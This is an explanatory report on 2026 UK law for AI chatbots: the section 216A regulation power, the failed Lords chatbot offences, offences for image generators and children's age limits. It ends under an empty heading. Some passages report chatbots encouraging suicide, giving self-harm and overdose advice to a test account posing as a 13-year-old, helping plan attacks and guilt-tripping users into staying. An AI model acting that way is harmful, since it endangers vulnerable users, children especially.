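In February 2026 the government promised to close a "legal loophole", and in March ministers told peers that the Act had "an uneven application" to generative AI. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport explained in December that two chatbots posing a similar risk can have different protections because they work differently.

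A message encouraging suicide is just as dangerous whether or not the chatbot searched the web to write it. A company could reduce its duties by removing a function for sharing conversations, without making its chatbot's answers any safer. The department also notes that parents and regulators find it harder to see what happens in private conversations, which may make them riskier in that respect.

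Rei-Anderson accepts that the Act leaves out many chatbots, but thinks the word "loophole" understates the problem. In his view, Parliament designed the Act mainly to limit the spread of harmful content on platforms, whereas a chatbot can create illegal content itself or harm someone directly in conversation. Extending the Act to chatbot companies would therefore not be enough, because its duties are not well suited to them.

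The wording of the duties gives Rei-Anderson some support. Section 9 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires companies to consider "how easily, quickly and widely content may be disseminated" when they assess the risk of illegal content. They must also consider the algorithms their service uses, but Rei-Anderson notes that the Act never defines "algorithm". He suspects that here it means the systems that choose which posts people see, not the model that writes a chatbot's answers. Section 10 requires companies to minimise how long the most serious illegal content stays on their service. This duty does little good in a private chat, because the only person likely to see the content has already seen it.

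Other parts of the Act fit his account less well. User-to-user services must also assess and reduce the risk of people using them to commit or facilitate a priority offence. This duty would make sense for a chatbot that helps someone plan a fraud, even if nobody else sees the conversation. The pornography rules already cover images that a tool generates for one person. For those rules, section 226 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* treats the company offering the tool as having control over what the tool generates.

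Parliament therefore did regulate private AI output in 2023, for pornography, which makes it harder to argue that such output falls outside the Act altogether. "Loophole" is also slightly misleading, since Parliament wrote a rule for this kind of content and limited it to age checks. The Act does not show whether Parliament deliberately left out other illegal output or failed to foresee how much of it chatbots would produce.

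The government is right that the Act treats similar risks differently, and Rei-Anderson is right that this results from how Parliament defined the services and their duties. They disagree more about the remedy. If the problem were only one of scope, Parliament could add chatbots to the list of regulated services and leave the duties as they are, but unsuitable duties would need to be rewritten.

Rei-Anderson warns that simply extending the Act could do harm. It might require Hugging Face, a site from which people download AI models, to assess every model it hosts for possible illegal output, and might push chatbot companies to monitor private conversations. He points to data protection law as an existing alternative, since the Information Commissioner's Office is already investigating X and xAI. Data protection law could help people whose photographs a chatbot has altered, but it is poorly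 suited to a message encouraging suicide, where the main harm has little to do with the use of personal data.

The government has partly accepted the case for different duties. In March it argued that chatbots needed "more tailored" ones. Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, also expects that chatbots would need tailored rules, but warns that these would add more complexity to an Act he already considers too prescriptive.

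## Section 216A, the power to extend the Act to AI services

Section 216A lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to deal with illegal AI-generated content. They could apply the existing illegal content duties to chatbot companies, write different duties, or do nothing. Both Houses of Parliament must approve any regulations but cannot change them. Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat and crossbench peers objected to giving ministers so much discretion. The government replied that it had to consult before it could settle the rules, and that Parliament could still reject them.

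### What ministers can use the power for

Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserted section 216A, which allows the Secretary of State to amend "any provision" of the Online Safety Act, with one exception. "Amend" includes repeal. The regulations must be for, or connected with, reducing the risks of harm to people in the UK from:

- illegal AI-generated content
- the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences.

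The power covers facilitating offences, so it extends to some conversations in which the chatbot writes nothing illegal. For instance, a chatbot might explain to a fraudster how banks check a customer's identity. The explanation may be lawful, but ministers could still require the company to reduce the risk of people using its chatbot for fraud.

Ministers could use the power to deal with a chatbot that helps someone plan a terrorist attack, because such help facilitates a priority offence. Baroness Kidron overlooked this when she complained in the Lords on 18 March that the clause dealt only with "illegal" harms and ignored chatbots' willingness to help plan crimes (Parallel Parliament has the debate). She was right that the clause leaves out harm from legal content. Ministers also could not use this part of the power for help with a crime that isn't on the Act's priority list.

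### Which services ministers could regulate

The power applies to any "AI service", meaning an internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small share of its content. The word "chatbot" does not appear in section 216A. An image generator, a search engine with AI summaries, a shop's automated customer assistant and X, which includes Grok, could all qualify. A model that someone runs offline on their own computer probably would not, because it is hard to call that an internet service.

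Section 216A also leaves "AI-generated" for the regulations to define. Kidron told the Lords that officials had drafted the scope as widely as possible but intended to narrow it later. She said they could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI or search, and called the clause "limitless in wording but uncertain in application".

Ministers can narrow the rules by exempting particular kinds of AI service from some or all of the new duties. They can also set threshold conditions, which the Act already uses to identify the social media and search services that have extra duties. Thresholds could exempt small companies, although a small companion app may be riskier than a large general-purpose chatbot.

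The regulations can also treat functions of the same service differently. Ministers could, for example, regulate image generation but not text, though that would do nothing about a chatbot that encourages suicide.

To cover companies based abroad, the regulations must contain tests for a link with the UK that are equivalent to the Act's existing ones. The UK government's memorandum of 2 March mentioned only the test based on the risk of harm, but section 216A also requires the one based on UK users and target markets.

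### Which duties and powers ministers could copy

Most of section 216A lists existing parts of the Online Safety Act that regulations could apply to AI services, as they stand or in a similar form.

| Existing part of the Act | What regulations could do |
|---|---|
| Illegal content duties on user-to-user and search services | Make AI providers assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, handle reports and complaints, protect free expression and privacy, and keep records |
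| Duties on certain large services to tackle fraudulent advertising | Apply them to AI providers, whether or not AI made the advertisement |
| Reporting of child sexual exploitation and abuse content | Make AI providers report such material when it is AI-generated |
| Fees that regulated companies pay towards Ofcom's work | Charge AI providers |
| Ofcom's register of risks | Make Ofcom assess the risks of illegal content and priority offences on AI services |
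| Ofcom's powers to demand information, enforce duties and impose fines | Extend them to AI providers |
| Ofcom's notices on terrorism and child abuse content | Extend them to AI-generated content of those kinds |
| Codes of practice and guidance | Let Ofcom write them for AI services |

The new rules could be stricter than those for social networks. Some of the Act's current duties, such as minimising how long content stays on a service, apply only to priority illegal content. Section 216A allows ministers to impose similar duties on AI providers for all illegal content. A chatbot company might then have to take proactive steps against material that a social network only has to remove once it knows about it.

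Ministers could write the regulations in two main ways. One is to change the Act's definitions so that a standalone chatbot counts as a user-to-user or search service, which would bring it under the existing duties. This would be simpler to draft, but chatbot companies would be subject to duties that Parliament wrote for other services, including the duty to consider how widely content might spread. Rei-Anderson's criticism of simply extending the Act would apply fully to this approach.

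The alternative is to give AI services duties of their own. Both the government and Lauro Fava of Pinsent Masons expected chatbots to need tailored rules. Fava's warning about complexity applies here, because a chatbot that searches the web could have existing search duties for some answers and new AI duties for others. Section 216A also allows ministers to avoid this overlap by removing AI services from the existing categories.

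Ministers may also change the Act's provisions on bots and automated tools. Some of these provisions affect how a company decides whether content made by software is illegal, which is difficult when an offence depends on what someone intended.

### What the power does not cover

Section 234, which defines harm as physical or psychological harm, is the only provision that ministers may not amend. This safeguard is useful because the power depends on reducing "risks of harm to individuals", so a minister who could redefine harm could widen the power.

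The two purposes do not include reducing harm from legal content. Lord Clement-Jones, who led for the Liberal Democrats in the debate, described chatbots that make users feel guilty for trying to end a conversation (Parallel Parliament). This may be manipulative, particularly towards a child, but it isn't usually a crime. Some measures against illegal content might also make chatbots less manipulative, but ministers could not make regulations under section 216A for that reason alone. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act gives them a separate power over children's access to internet services.

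Many campaigners complained mainly about this gap. On 10 March, 31 organisations and individuals urged Parliament to reject the government's approach because it did not address wider harms, according to MLex's *Criminalize unsafe AI chatbots, campaigners urge UK government* (2026). They supported Kidron's rival plan to make it a crime to deploy unsafe chatbots.

Kidron also objected that the clause gave families nowhere to go for help when a chatbot harms a child. The regulations could require companies to run complaints procedures, since these are among the duties ministers can copy, but nothing they can copy would require Ofcom to resolve individual complaints. Ofcom does not do this under the current Act either.

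Ministers do not have to use the power. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who took the clause through the Lords, therefore overstated its effect when he told peers on 16 April that it would "ensure" that all relevant services had to comply with the illegal content duties (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026)).

### How the clause passed

Ministers tabled the clause on 2 March 2026, when the bill had finished its main stages in the Commons and was at report stage in the Lords. The Lords approved it on 18 March by 83 votes to 64. Labour peers cast 81 of the 83 votes in favour, according to the voting list in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). Those against included 37 Conservatives, 13 Liberal Democrats and 11 crossbenchers. At the bill's third reading a week later, a Conservative speaker complained that the vote was held "outrageously late" in the day (Parallel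 Parliament).

Opponents of the clause had different objections. Kidron, who voted against it, thought it promised too little protection. Lord Davies of Gower, for the Conservatives, thought it gave ministers too much power, but he had doubts about Kidron's proposal too. The Lords also voted for her new offences that day, so the bill returned to the Commons with both plans.

MPs had little chance to examine either plan. The House of Commons Library (2026) counted 532 Lords amendments to the bill, which the Commons began considering on 14 April. That day, MPs rejected Kidron's offences (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*) but kept the government's power.

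Instead of Kidron's offences, the government offered the duty to report its progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026. That duty became section 249 of the Crime and Policing Act. Ministers can avoid it only by laying draft regulations first. They have promised regulations only for 2027, so they will presumably have to produce the report.

Hanson called the duty a "clear and concrete demonstration" that the government intended to act. Kidron called it "process, not action" (Parallel Parliament). Her description is closer to what section 249 requires. Ministers must report on their progress even if they have made none, and the section sets no deadline for the regulations. It does require them to account publicly for any delay. The consultation opened on 8 December, about three weeks before the reporting deadline, so the duty may have encouraged ministers to start it by the end of the year.

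### How Parliament would approve the regulations

Regulations under section 216A must follow the draft affirmative procedure. The minister lays a draft before Parliament, each House debates it and votes, and the minister can make the regulations only if both approve. Neither House can amend the draft, so MPs who supported nine duties in it and objected to a tenth would have to accept or reject all ten.

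A government with a Commons majority rarely loses such a vote. The Lords can also reject regulations, but peers are usually reluctant to overrule the elected House. Ministers may still withdraw a draft and change it if they fear defeat.

Section 216A does not oblige ministers to consult anyone before they make regulations, although they have chosen to consult. The same bill required consultation before ministers used some of its less controversial powers, such as changing how long courts can close premises that cause disorder. The section 216A power has no expiry date, and ministers can use it more than once.

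### Why ministers wanted a power instead of full rules

The March memorandum gave speed, as well as the lack of evidence before a consultation, as a reason for taking a power. Chatbots were changing quickly, and ministers wanted to be able to respond without "waiting for another suitable bill".

They still argued that the power was "appropriately constrained and predictable". Ministers could use it only for its two purposes, and the duties they imposed would resemble those already in the Act. The memorandum acknowledged "the Henry VIII nature of the power" and gave this as a reason for requiring a vote in both Houses.

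The argument about evidence is a good reason for leaving detailed rules out of the bill, because nobody had settled which duties would suit a chatbot and rules written in two weeks might have been bad ones. But ministers could have put the main decisions in the bill and left the details for later, as they did with another late addition, a register of people convicted of child cruelty. The same memorandum explained that the bill would set out the "essential core policy" on the register, including who would be on it, and leave administrative detail to regulations. For AI services, the bill did not settle which companies would have duties or what those duties would be.

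The argument about speed has since weakened. Ministers gained the power on 29 April and took more than seven months to open a consultation. They would also have had to consult before introducing a new bill, so the power saves only the time a bill would take in Parliament.

That saving may be small. England and Fox (2026), in *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny*, a briefing for the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, say that regulations of this type usually take weeks. A short bill on a single subject can also pass in weeks, or even days. But the government would still have to find time for the bill, and MPs and peers could try to add amendments that ministers did not want. Critics of the power object that Parliament has lost the chance to propose such amendments.

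### The Henry VIII objection

A Henry VIII power lets ministers change an Act of Parliament by regulations. The name refers to a 1539 law that gave the king's proclamations the force of law. Such powers are common, but ministers often use them for limited changes, such as updating a list. Davies called it "almost unprecedented" to let a minister amend an entire Act.

Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a peer from the governing Labour Party, was also uneasy. He welcomed the government's willingness to act but warned that some of the powers went "dangerously beyond what this House would normally agree" (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Cass contributions to the Crime and Policing Bill 2024-26*, 2026). Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex who advises the Online Safety Act Network, estimated that the government's proposals amounted to adding about another third to the Online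 Safety Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*.

Lord Russell of Liverpool, a crossbencher, drew on his experience of the Lords committee that examines regulations. He said the quality of regulations was often "lamentable", and that departments frequently sent them to Parliament without a proper explanation or any assessment of their impact. His criticism included several recent sets of regulations under the Online Safety Act. He also teased the Conservatives for suddenly opposing Henry VIII powers after creating many of them in government.

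England and Fox challenge the government's claim that the power is predictable. Section 216A states that regulations may "include" the duties it lists, and the Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee has repeatedly warned that this word does not limit a power to the examples listed. In their view, ministers could also use section 216A to create criminal offences or to give themselves further powers, and those powers might then receive less scrutiny. Section 216A expressly allows one such power, to set the threshold conditions.

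Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, suggested that new offences could apply to users as well as companies. For instance, ministers might make it a crime to possess an AI tool designed to produce illegal content. Section 216A does not rule this out, though the government had not proposed it and a court might hesitate to read such an important power into general wording.

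The Lords committee does not appear to have reported on the clause. Parliament's page for the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists two reports by the committee, from September and December 2025, both before ministers tabled the clause. According to England and Fox, the committee generally expects ministers to give a clear and compelling justification for a Henry VIII power, in proportion to how much they could do with it. Local Government Lawyer's *Peers criticise growing use of 'Henry VIII' powers by successive governments* reports that the Lords Constitution Committee has criticised governments for using broad powers to decide policy and create offences, though that criticism was not about this bill.

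The government's own guidance supports the objection. It advises departments that the more significant a legal change is, the stronger the case for putting it in an Act. It also warns them against taking a power merely because they have not had time to develop a policy. Lord Hermer, as Attorney General, argued in 2024 that recent governments had relied too heavily on such powers, but he voted for this one.

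Civil-liberties groups are less clearly on record against section 216A. The Open Rights Group's *Online harms* criticised "Henry VIII" powers after the February announcement, but it was referring to the children's bill. Press reports sometimes confused the two powers. Computing's *Government seeks sweeping powers to tackle online harms* reported that the children's power "goes further" because it would let ministers modify existing Acts. Section 216A actually goes further on that point, because its purpose is to change an Act, whereas England and Fox explain that the version of the children's power they examined allowed changes to Acts only as a consequence of other new rules.

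### How strong the objection is

Ministers have to keep to the two purposes, and both Houses have to approve any changes, so some of the criticism was exaggerated. The Conservative speaker at third reading, for example, claimed that ministers could amend the whole Act "as they wish" and that "parliamentarians will have no say".

Davies warned that a future government led by Reform UK, a right-wing party, could use the power to remove all regulation of AI. That would be difficult, because regulations made under the power must aim to reduce harm, and a court could strike down any that did not. A government hostile to regulation could more easily leave the power unused or write weak duties with many exemptions.

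Strict regulations could also be challenged in court. Courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can overturn regulations that go beyond the minister's power or breach human rights. England and Fox argue that this is a particular danger for online safety rules, which often affect free expression and privacy. A chatbot company could therefore ask a court to overturn duties made under section 216A, which it could not do if Parliament had put them in the Act. Even an unsuccessful case might delay the duties.

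The more persuasive objection is that MPs and peers approved the power before ministers had decided which services to regulate or how, and will be unable to amend those decisions when they see them. Hanson's main reply on 18 March was that ministers would consult first and that the Lords could reject the regulations. This answers the charge that ministers can act alone, but it still leaves Parliament without a way to improve the rules.

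As a partial remedy, Clement-Jones proposed that the government commit to the equivalent of the "super-affirmative" procedure for significant decisions. Under this procedure, ministers publish a draft for Parliament to examine and must consider its comments before putting a final version to the vote. He also wanted an assurance that ministers would not use the power to change the law for services without AI. Section 216A does not explicitly prevent this, although any such change would have to be connected with the section's purposes.

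On 16 April, Hanson offered something similar to the first of these requests, promising that the government would share draft regulations with the relevant select committees in both Houses, opposition spokespeople and Kidron before laying them. If ministers do so early enough, Parliament could still influence the text. But the promise came from Starmer's government and is not in the Act, so Burnham's ministers are not legally obliged to keep it.

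## Criminal offences for harmful AI tools, enacted and proposed

On the day the House of Lords approved section 216A, it voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. MPs rejected the proposal in April 2026, and the Crime and Policing Act contains no such offence, although two law firms reported that it does. The Act does criminalise making or supplying tools for generating child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images of real people. It also gives social media and search companies 48 hours to remove intimate images that victims report. These measures mostly concern purpose-built tools and the sharing of images, so they do little about general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

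### What the Lords voted for

Baroness Kidron's co-sponsors were Lord Stevenson (Labour), Lord Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat), Viscount Colville (crossbench) and Baroness Morgan (non-affiliated). UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Marshalled List of Motions and Amendments* contains the full text of their plan, which had two main offences.

The narrower offence concerned chatbots that promote terrorism or real-world violence, help with tactics or targets, threaten national security, or encourage activity that endangers the public. The broader one covered anything that counts as illegal content under the Online Safety Act, whatever the user's age. For users under 18, it also covered:

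- content that the Act classes as harmful to children
- content likely to mislead a child into thinking the chatbot is human
- designs that manipulate or pressure a child into using the chatbot for longer
- content that is "detrimental to equality of treatment" or puts personal information at risk.

A company could commit either offence by supplying a chatbot that produced such content, by failing to assess the risk, or by failing to reduce it. The text did not require the company to have intended the content or known about it. The maximum sentence was five years in prison, which could also apply to managers who consented to the offence or connived in it.

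Under the broader offence, a proper risk assessment had to include red teaming, in which testers try to make a chatbot misbehave. Makers of companion chatbots also had to consider sycophancy and emotional manipulation. Companies had to moderate their chatbots' output and let users report problems. If someone asked about suicide, the chatbot had to refer them to the Samaritans or a similar service.

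No company can guarantee that its chatbot will never produce illegal content, so the defences would have mattered a great deal. A company could have avoided conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and had given users a clear way to report content. In practice, the offence would have resembled a duty to take reasonable care, except that the company would have had to prove it had done so and its managers could have gone to prison.

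The plan also gave people a right not to suffer serious harm from such content. A court could order a provider to change its chatbot, though the clause did not mention compensation. Ofcom could ask a court to restrict access to a chatbot, but only if the company committed the offence while providing a service that the Online Safety Act already regulated. That excluded many of the standalone chatbots that had prompted the debate.

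Some of the drafting was poor. The phrase "detrimental to equality of treatment" is a vague basis for a prison sentence. One clause on companion chatbots, read literally, required companies to ensure that a chatbot did suggest its users should have no other relationships. Kidron told peers she was willing to work with the government to improve the text.

Peers approved the plan by 203 votes to 148, defeating the government. Parallel Parliament lists 79 Conservatives, 46 Liberal Democrats and 45 crossbenchers in favour. Labour peers cast 142 of the 148 votes against, but Stevenson and two others rebelled. The vote was formally on the terrorism and violence offence, but the other clauses also went into the bill.

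### The case for a chatbot offence

Kidron's main argument was that the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person, so when one harms a child there is "no perpetrator to pursue". The offences she proposed would have made the company the perpetrator.

She described the case of Sewell Setzer, an American boy who killed himself after forming a relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, had visited Parliament two weeks earlier. Kidron also cited tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan attacks in the United States, including on a school and a synagogue. She said 45 expert organisations supported her amendments (the speech is on Parallel Parliament).

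Baroness Owen, a Conservative, added evidence about violence against women, citing a report that Durham and Swansea universities had published that day (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Debates between Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge and Viscount Colville*, 2026). The report blamed chatbots' design choices and failures in their safety mechanisms.

Colville had earlier told peers about a test of ChatGPT by the Online Safety Act Network, a group that works on how the Act is applied. The Network opened an account posing as a 13-year-old. Within two minutes the chatbot discussed mental health and eating disorders and gave advice about self-harm, and within 40 minutes it provided information about overdosing (Parallel Parliament).

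A test with one persona can show that a chatbot's safeguards may fail, but not how often. The result still helps compare the two plans, because some of what a chatbot tells a child about self-harm may be dangerous without being criminal. The Lords' offence would have covered it as content harmful to children, whereas section 216A does not let ministers make rules just to reduce harm from legal content.

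### Why the government preferred regulation

Sarah Jones, the policing minister, told MPs on 14 April that regulation was "a more effective and proportionate tool than the criminal law". It would cover more services, apply to companies based abroad and let ministers consult experts on the details (Parallel Parliament).

Her point about foreign companies was strong. The Online Safety Act contains tests for when it applies to a foreign service, but the Lords' clauses had no similar tests. Prosecutors might have struggled to show that an American company had committed the offence in Britain, and then to bring its managers before a British court.

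Jones said the Lords' offences would miss image generators and AI toys such as Gabbo, but she was only partly right. The clauses defined a chatbot as a system that mimics a human or human conversation, which would exclude a plain image generator. A talking toy is less clear. It mimics conversation, but the definition also required a system able to generate "text, images and other content", and a toy that only speaks might not qualify. Jones said the government's amendment in lieu would capture these services. That amendment only required a progress report, so she presumably meant the optional power in section 216A.

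Lord Hanson had made a different argument when peers first debated Kidron's proposals in committee. He said that Ofcom mainly enforces the Online Safety Act through civil penalties, and that criminal liability for chatbots did not fit that system. But the government did accept criminal liability for technology companies in other cases. The same bill created offences for people who make or supply harmful image generators, and made it a crime to disobey certain decisions by Ofcom.

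The government's position is more consistent if it treats products differently according to their purpose. Someone who builds a tool to undress people in images has a harmful purpose that a court can identify. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot usually has no such purpose, so the question is whether it took enough care. Regulators often decide such questions, but criminal courts do too, for instance in health and safety cases.

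### How the offences fell

The Commons rejected the offences on 14 April without a separate vote. Parallel Parliament shows that MPs voted on several other Lords amendments that evening but rejected the chatbot clauses as a group.

On 16 April, Kidron asked the Lords to insist on her clauses. Hanson replied that both sides agreed on the need to tackle illegal AI content and disagreed only about the most effective way to do it (Parallel Parliament). He understated the difference, because the offences she proposed also covered some legal content shown to children. She lost by 121 votes to 115 (Parallel Parliament). Far fewer peers voted than in March, and the number of Conservatives supporting her fell from 79 to 46. A win would only have sent the clauses back to the Commons, where the government had a majority.

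The government instead offered a progress report, a nominal concession that created no new liability for companies, no protection from harmful but legal content and no right to go to court.

Several law firms have nevertheless described the outcome incorrectly. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* and Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* both state that the Act creates an offence of making available a chatbot that produces prohibited content. That offence was in the bill when it left the Lords in March, but it is not in the Act.

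RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) treated the offences as a current proposal on 11 June, eight weeks after they had failed. It also reported that, for adult users, the offences covered only terrorism, violence and threats to national security or public safety. In fact, the broader offence covered all illegal content.

Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) mentions no chatbot offence and correctly says that the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* "only lays the groundwork" for regulating AI services. The government's factsheet on the Act lists only one measure under "AI harms", the power to make regulations.

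### Generators of child sexual abuse images

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. The thing can be a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is five years. The official online text of the Act marks section 72 as not yet in force. The section covers England and Wales, but according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the offence will apply throughout the UK.

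It was already illegal to make or possess the images themselves, including AI-generated ones. But existing law did not cover a model that someone had fine-tuned (trained further) to produce them. Under the new offence, prosecutors will not need to find any images the model has made.

The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the tool for, not on everything it can do. Someone who downloads a general-purpose image model and fine-tunes it to produce abuse images commits the offence, but the company that released the model does not commit it merely because users could misuse the model.

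To cover general-purpose models, Kidron proposed a duty to assess this risk. Online services, including generative AI providers, would have had to agree safety measures with Ofcom or, if Ofcom did not regulate them, with the National Crime Agency. She cited Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download. The BBC had reported that people were using it to create abuse images, and Stanford researchers then found such images in its training data (Parallel Parliament's *All 9 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026)). The Lords rejected the duty on 2 March by 145 votes to 121, as Parallel Parliament records. Ministers could now impose a similar duty on AI services under section 216A.

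Because the offence covers possession, researchers who test these tools could break the law. The Act therefore lets ministers authorise organisations to possess them for suitable purposes, such as finding out what the tools can do.

### Generators of intimate images

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply something "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". These are fake images that appear to show a real person in an intimate state. The maximum sentence is three years.

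A person meets this test if a "reasonable person", considering all the circumstances, would think they were making or supplying the tool for that use. A company therefore could not avoid liability simply by advertising a nudification app as a fashion tool. It has a defence if it proves it took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool to make intimate images without consent.

This wording could conceivably apply to a general-purpose chatbot. If a company advertised its chatbot's ability to undress people, or knew many users were doing this and left the function available, a court might conclude that it was supplying the chatbot for that use. A chatbot that normally refuses such requests would be very unlikely to qualify, even if a few users got around its safeguards. Jones told MPs that services such as Grok would have to remove non-consensual images under the separate power to extend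 the Online Safety Act. Ministers did not present the offence as their way of regulating general-purpose chatbots.

Section 99 explicitly covers acts abroad by British people and companies, but not by foreign ones. To convict a foreign chatbot company, prosecutors would probably have to show that it supplied the tool in England or Wales. Jones had cited much the same difficulty when arguing against the Lords' chatbot offence.

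Unlike the offence for child sexual abuse images, section 99 does not make it a crime to possess a generator. Peers voted to add a possession offence, but MPs rejected it. Jones argued that the offence would make little difference because people often use these tools online without possessing them. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, had warned that an earlier version could criminalise legitimate medical software.

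The Act will also make creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking for one, a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, according to Osborne Clarke. Ministers could then use section 216A to require providers of standalone chatbots to stop users from creating these images.

### The 48-hour removal rule

Starmer announced the removal rule on 19 February, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2026). Owen had already proposed one, and Westminster Brief reports that she thanked the government for responding with its own version.

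User-to-user services must have systems designed to remove a reported intimate image as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours at most. The systems must also deal with any copies the company identifies, including versions that are substantially the same. Search services have the same deadline to stop people finding the image through them. The person in the image, or someone acting for them, must make the report and declare that it is truthful. A company need not remove the image if it considers the image outside the rule or believes the report came from someone not entitled to make it.

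Peers wanted tougher enforcement, and on 25 March they voted by 306 to 145 to make companies publish their average removal times (Parallel Parliament). The bill they sent to the Commons also included a fine of £39,000 for each further 24 hours that an image stayed up. MPs removed both provisions. Instead, a company commits a crime if it disobeys an Ofcom decision requiring it to deal with reported images, and its senior executives could be liable too. Jones promised that the government would use existing powers to require companies to be open about how quickly they remove images.

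The Act also requires ministers to designate a registry of non-consensual intimate images, so that companies can recognise known images without waiting for a new report from the victim.

The rule applies to AI-generated images as well as photographs, but only on services that the Online Safety Act already regulates. If someone uses a standalone chatbot to make an image of a woman, she has nothing to report under the rule until the image appears on a social network or in search results, and she may not know that it exists. If the rule had applied in January, it could have helped the people shown undressed in Grok's images on X, but only after they had found the images, and perhaps after thousands of others had seen them.

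### Which measures apply to a general-purpose chatbot

| Measure | General-purpose chatbot | Purpose-built image generator | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lords' chatbot offences | Yes | Only if it also mimics a human or human conversation | Rejected in April 2026 |
| Child sexual abuse image-generator offence | No, unless someone makes or adapts it for this use | Yes | Enacted, but marked as not yet in force |
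| Intimate image-generator offence | Only if a reasonable person would think the company supplies it for this use | Yes | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| 48-hour removal rule | Only for images on a user-to-user service or in search results | The same | Enacted |

The enacted measures in the table all concern images, so none would apply to the advice ChatGPT gave the supposed 13-year-old, which was text.

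## Children, chatbots and age limits

The British government has decided against a minimum age for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. It plans to keep under-18s away from sexual chatbots and to make other chatbots give them regular breaks, but it has not yet made regulations for either plan. It has gone further on social media. On 8 December 2026 it put before Parliament a ban on accounts for under-16s. These plans are separate from the illegal content duties, which would protect users of all ages, and they rest on a different power. They deal with risks such as emotional dependence, which can harm a child without anyone breaking the law.

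### What Starmer promised in February

In February 2026, Starmer promised a power to act on the results of a consultation without waiting for a new Act, according to the UK government's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the consultation's official page. He did not promise to keep under-16s off AI chatbots. He left the consultation to consider, among other questions, whether to restrict children's use of them.

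The consultation also covered how to stop children getting round age limits. One way they can do this is with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends internet traffic through a server elsewhere, so that someone in Britain can appear to be in a country without the same age checks. The government asked whether to restrict children's access to VPNs but did not commit to doing so.

Even the social media ban was undecided. The government had at first ruled one out, and peers had tried to force one by writing it into the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, according to Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026). In *Government consultation on children's online safety to look at AI chatbots*, Diciu quotes Julia Lopez, the Conservative science spokeswoman, calling the consultation a way to stop Labour MPs who wanted to vote for her party's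 ban from doing so.

### What the consultation asked

The consultation opened on 2 March and closed on 26 May. It had one survey for anyone, one for parents and carers of people aged 21 and under, and one for people aged 10 to 21.

The government asked about minimum ages for using chatbots and limits on particular chatbot features. Before the launch, it said it wanted views on whether a chatbot's realism and ability to mimic human relationships could put children at risk. It acknowledged that the effects of emotional dependence on chatbots were "not fully known".

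Other questions covered overnight curfews, VPNs and the age of digital consent. The last of these is the age, currently 13 in the UK, from which an online service can rely on a child's own consent to use their personal data. Raising it would not by itself bar younger children from a service, because their parents could consent for them.

Ministers presented a minimum age for social media as an open question. Their statement of 2 March, in Parallel Parliament's *"Growing up in the Online World" Consultation* (2026), set calls for a minimum age against a warning from leading children's charities. The charities feared that barred children might move to sites with weaker rules, and that teenagers would not be ready for the online world when they were older.

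### Who answered, and what they wanted

The government published its decisions in two stages, starting in June with a progress statement, DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026). The statement reported 116,211 responses, including more than 54,000 from parents, 14,000 from children and 600 from organisations.

That total combines the three surveys with separate opinion polls. The polls used nationally representative panels, but anyone could answer the surveys, so parents who were already worried were probably more likely to take part. Of the parents who responded to the consultation, 90% wanted a minimum age of at least 16 for social media. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) later shortened this to "9 in 10 parents backing a social media ban" in its *Fact sheet* (2026). That wording sounds like a finding about all parents, but the figure covers only those who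 responded.

Children were much less keen on a minimum age of 16 for all social media. In their survey, 19% wanted one, 47% wanted under-16s to keep access to some platforms, and 34% opposed age restrictions. The last two figures come from the second stage of the government's response, published in July under the same title, DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026).

Parents and younger respondents were closer in their views on chatbots. More than 90% of parents and 66% of younger respondents supported a minimum age, though they may not have wanted it to be 16. Among parents, 95% wanted limits on what chatbots can do with children. The progress statement gives the figure for "children" as 74%, but elsewhere attributes it to people aged 16 to 21. If the second description is right, many of these respondents were adults, and none would have been affected by a limit for under-16s.

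More than 80% of respondents to the full survey raised sexual content, making it one of the most common worries. In July DSIT added that 80% of these respondents saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, as did 68% of those aged 16 to 21. Parents and young people agreed that the main benefits were finding information and help with learning.

The responses are good evidence that many parents want the government to act. They are weaker evidence of harm, because most respondents gave an opinion about a risk, and parents often cannot see what their children discuss with a chatbot.

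Illingworth (2026), in *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer*, reports that at seven events run alongside the consultation, young people most often asked for companies to label AI-generated content. He found no mention of labelling in the government's response.

### The power over children's access

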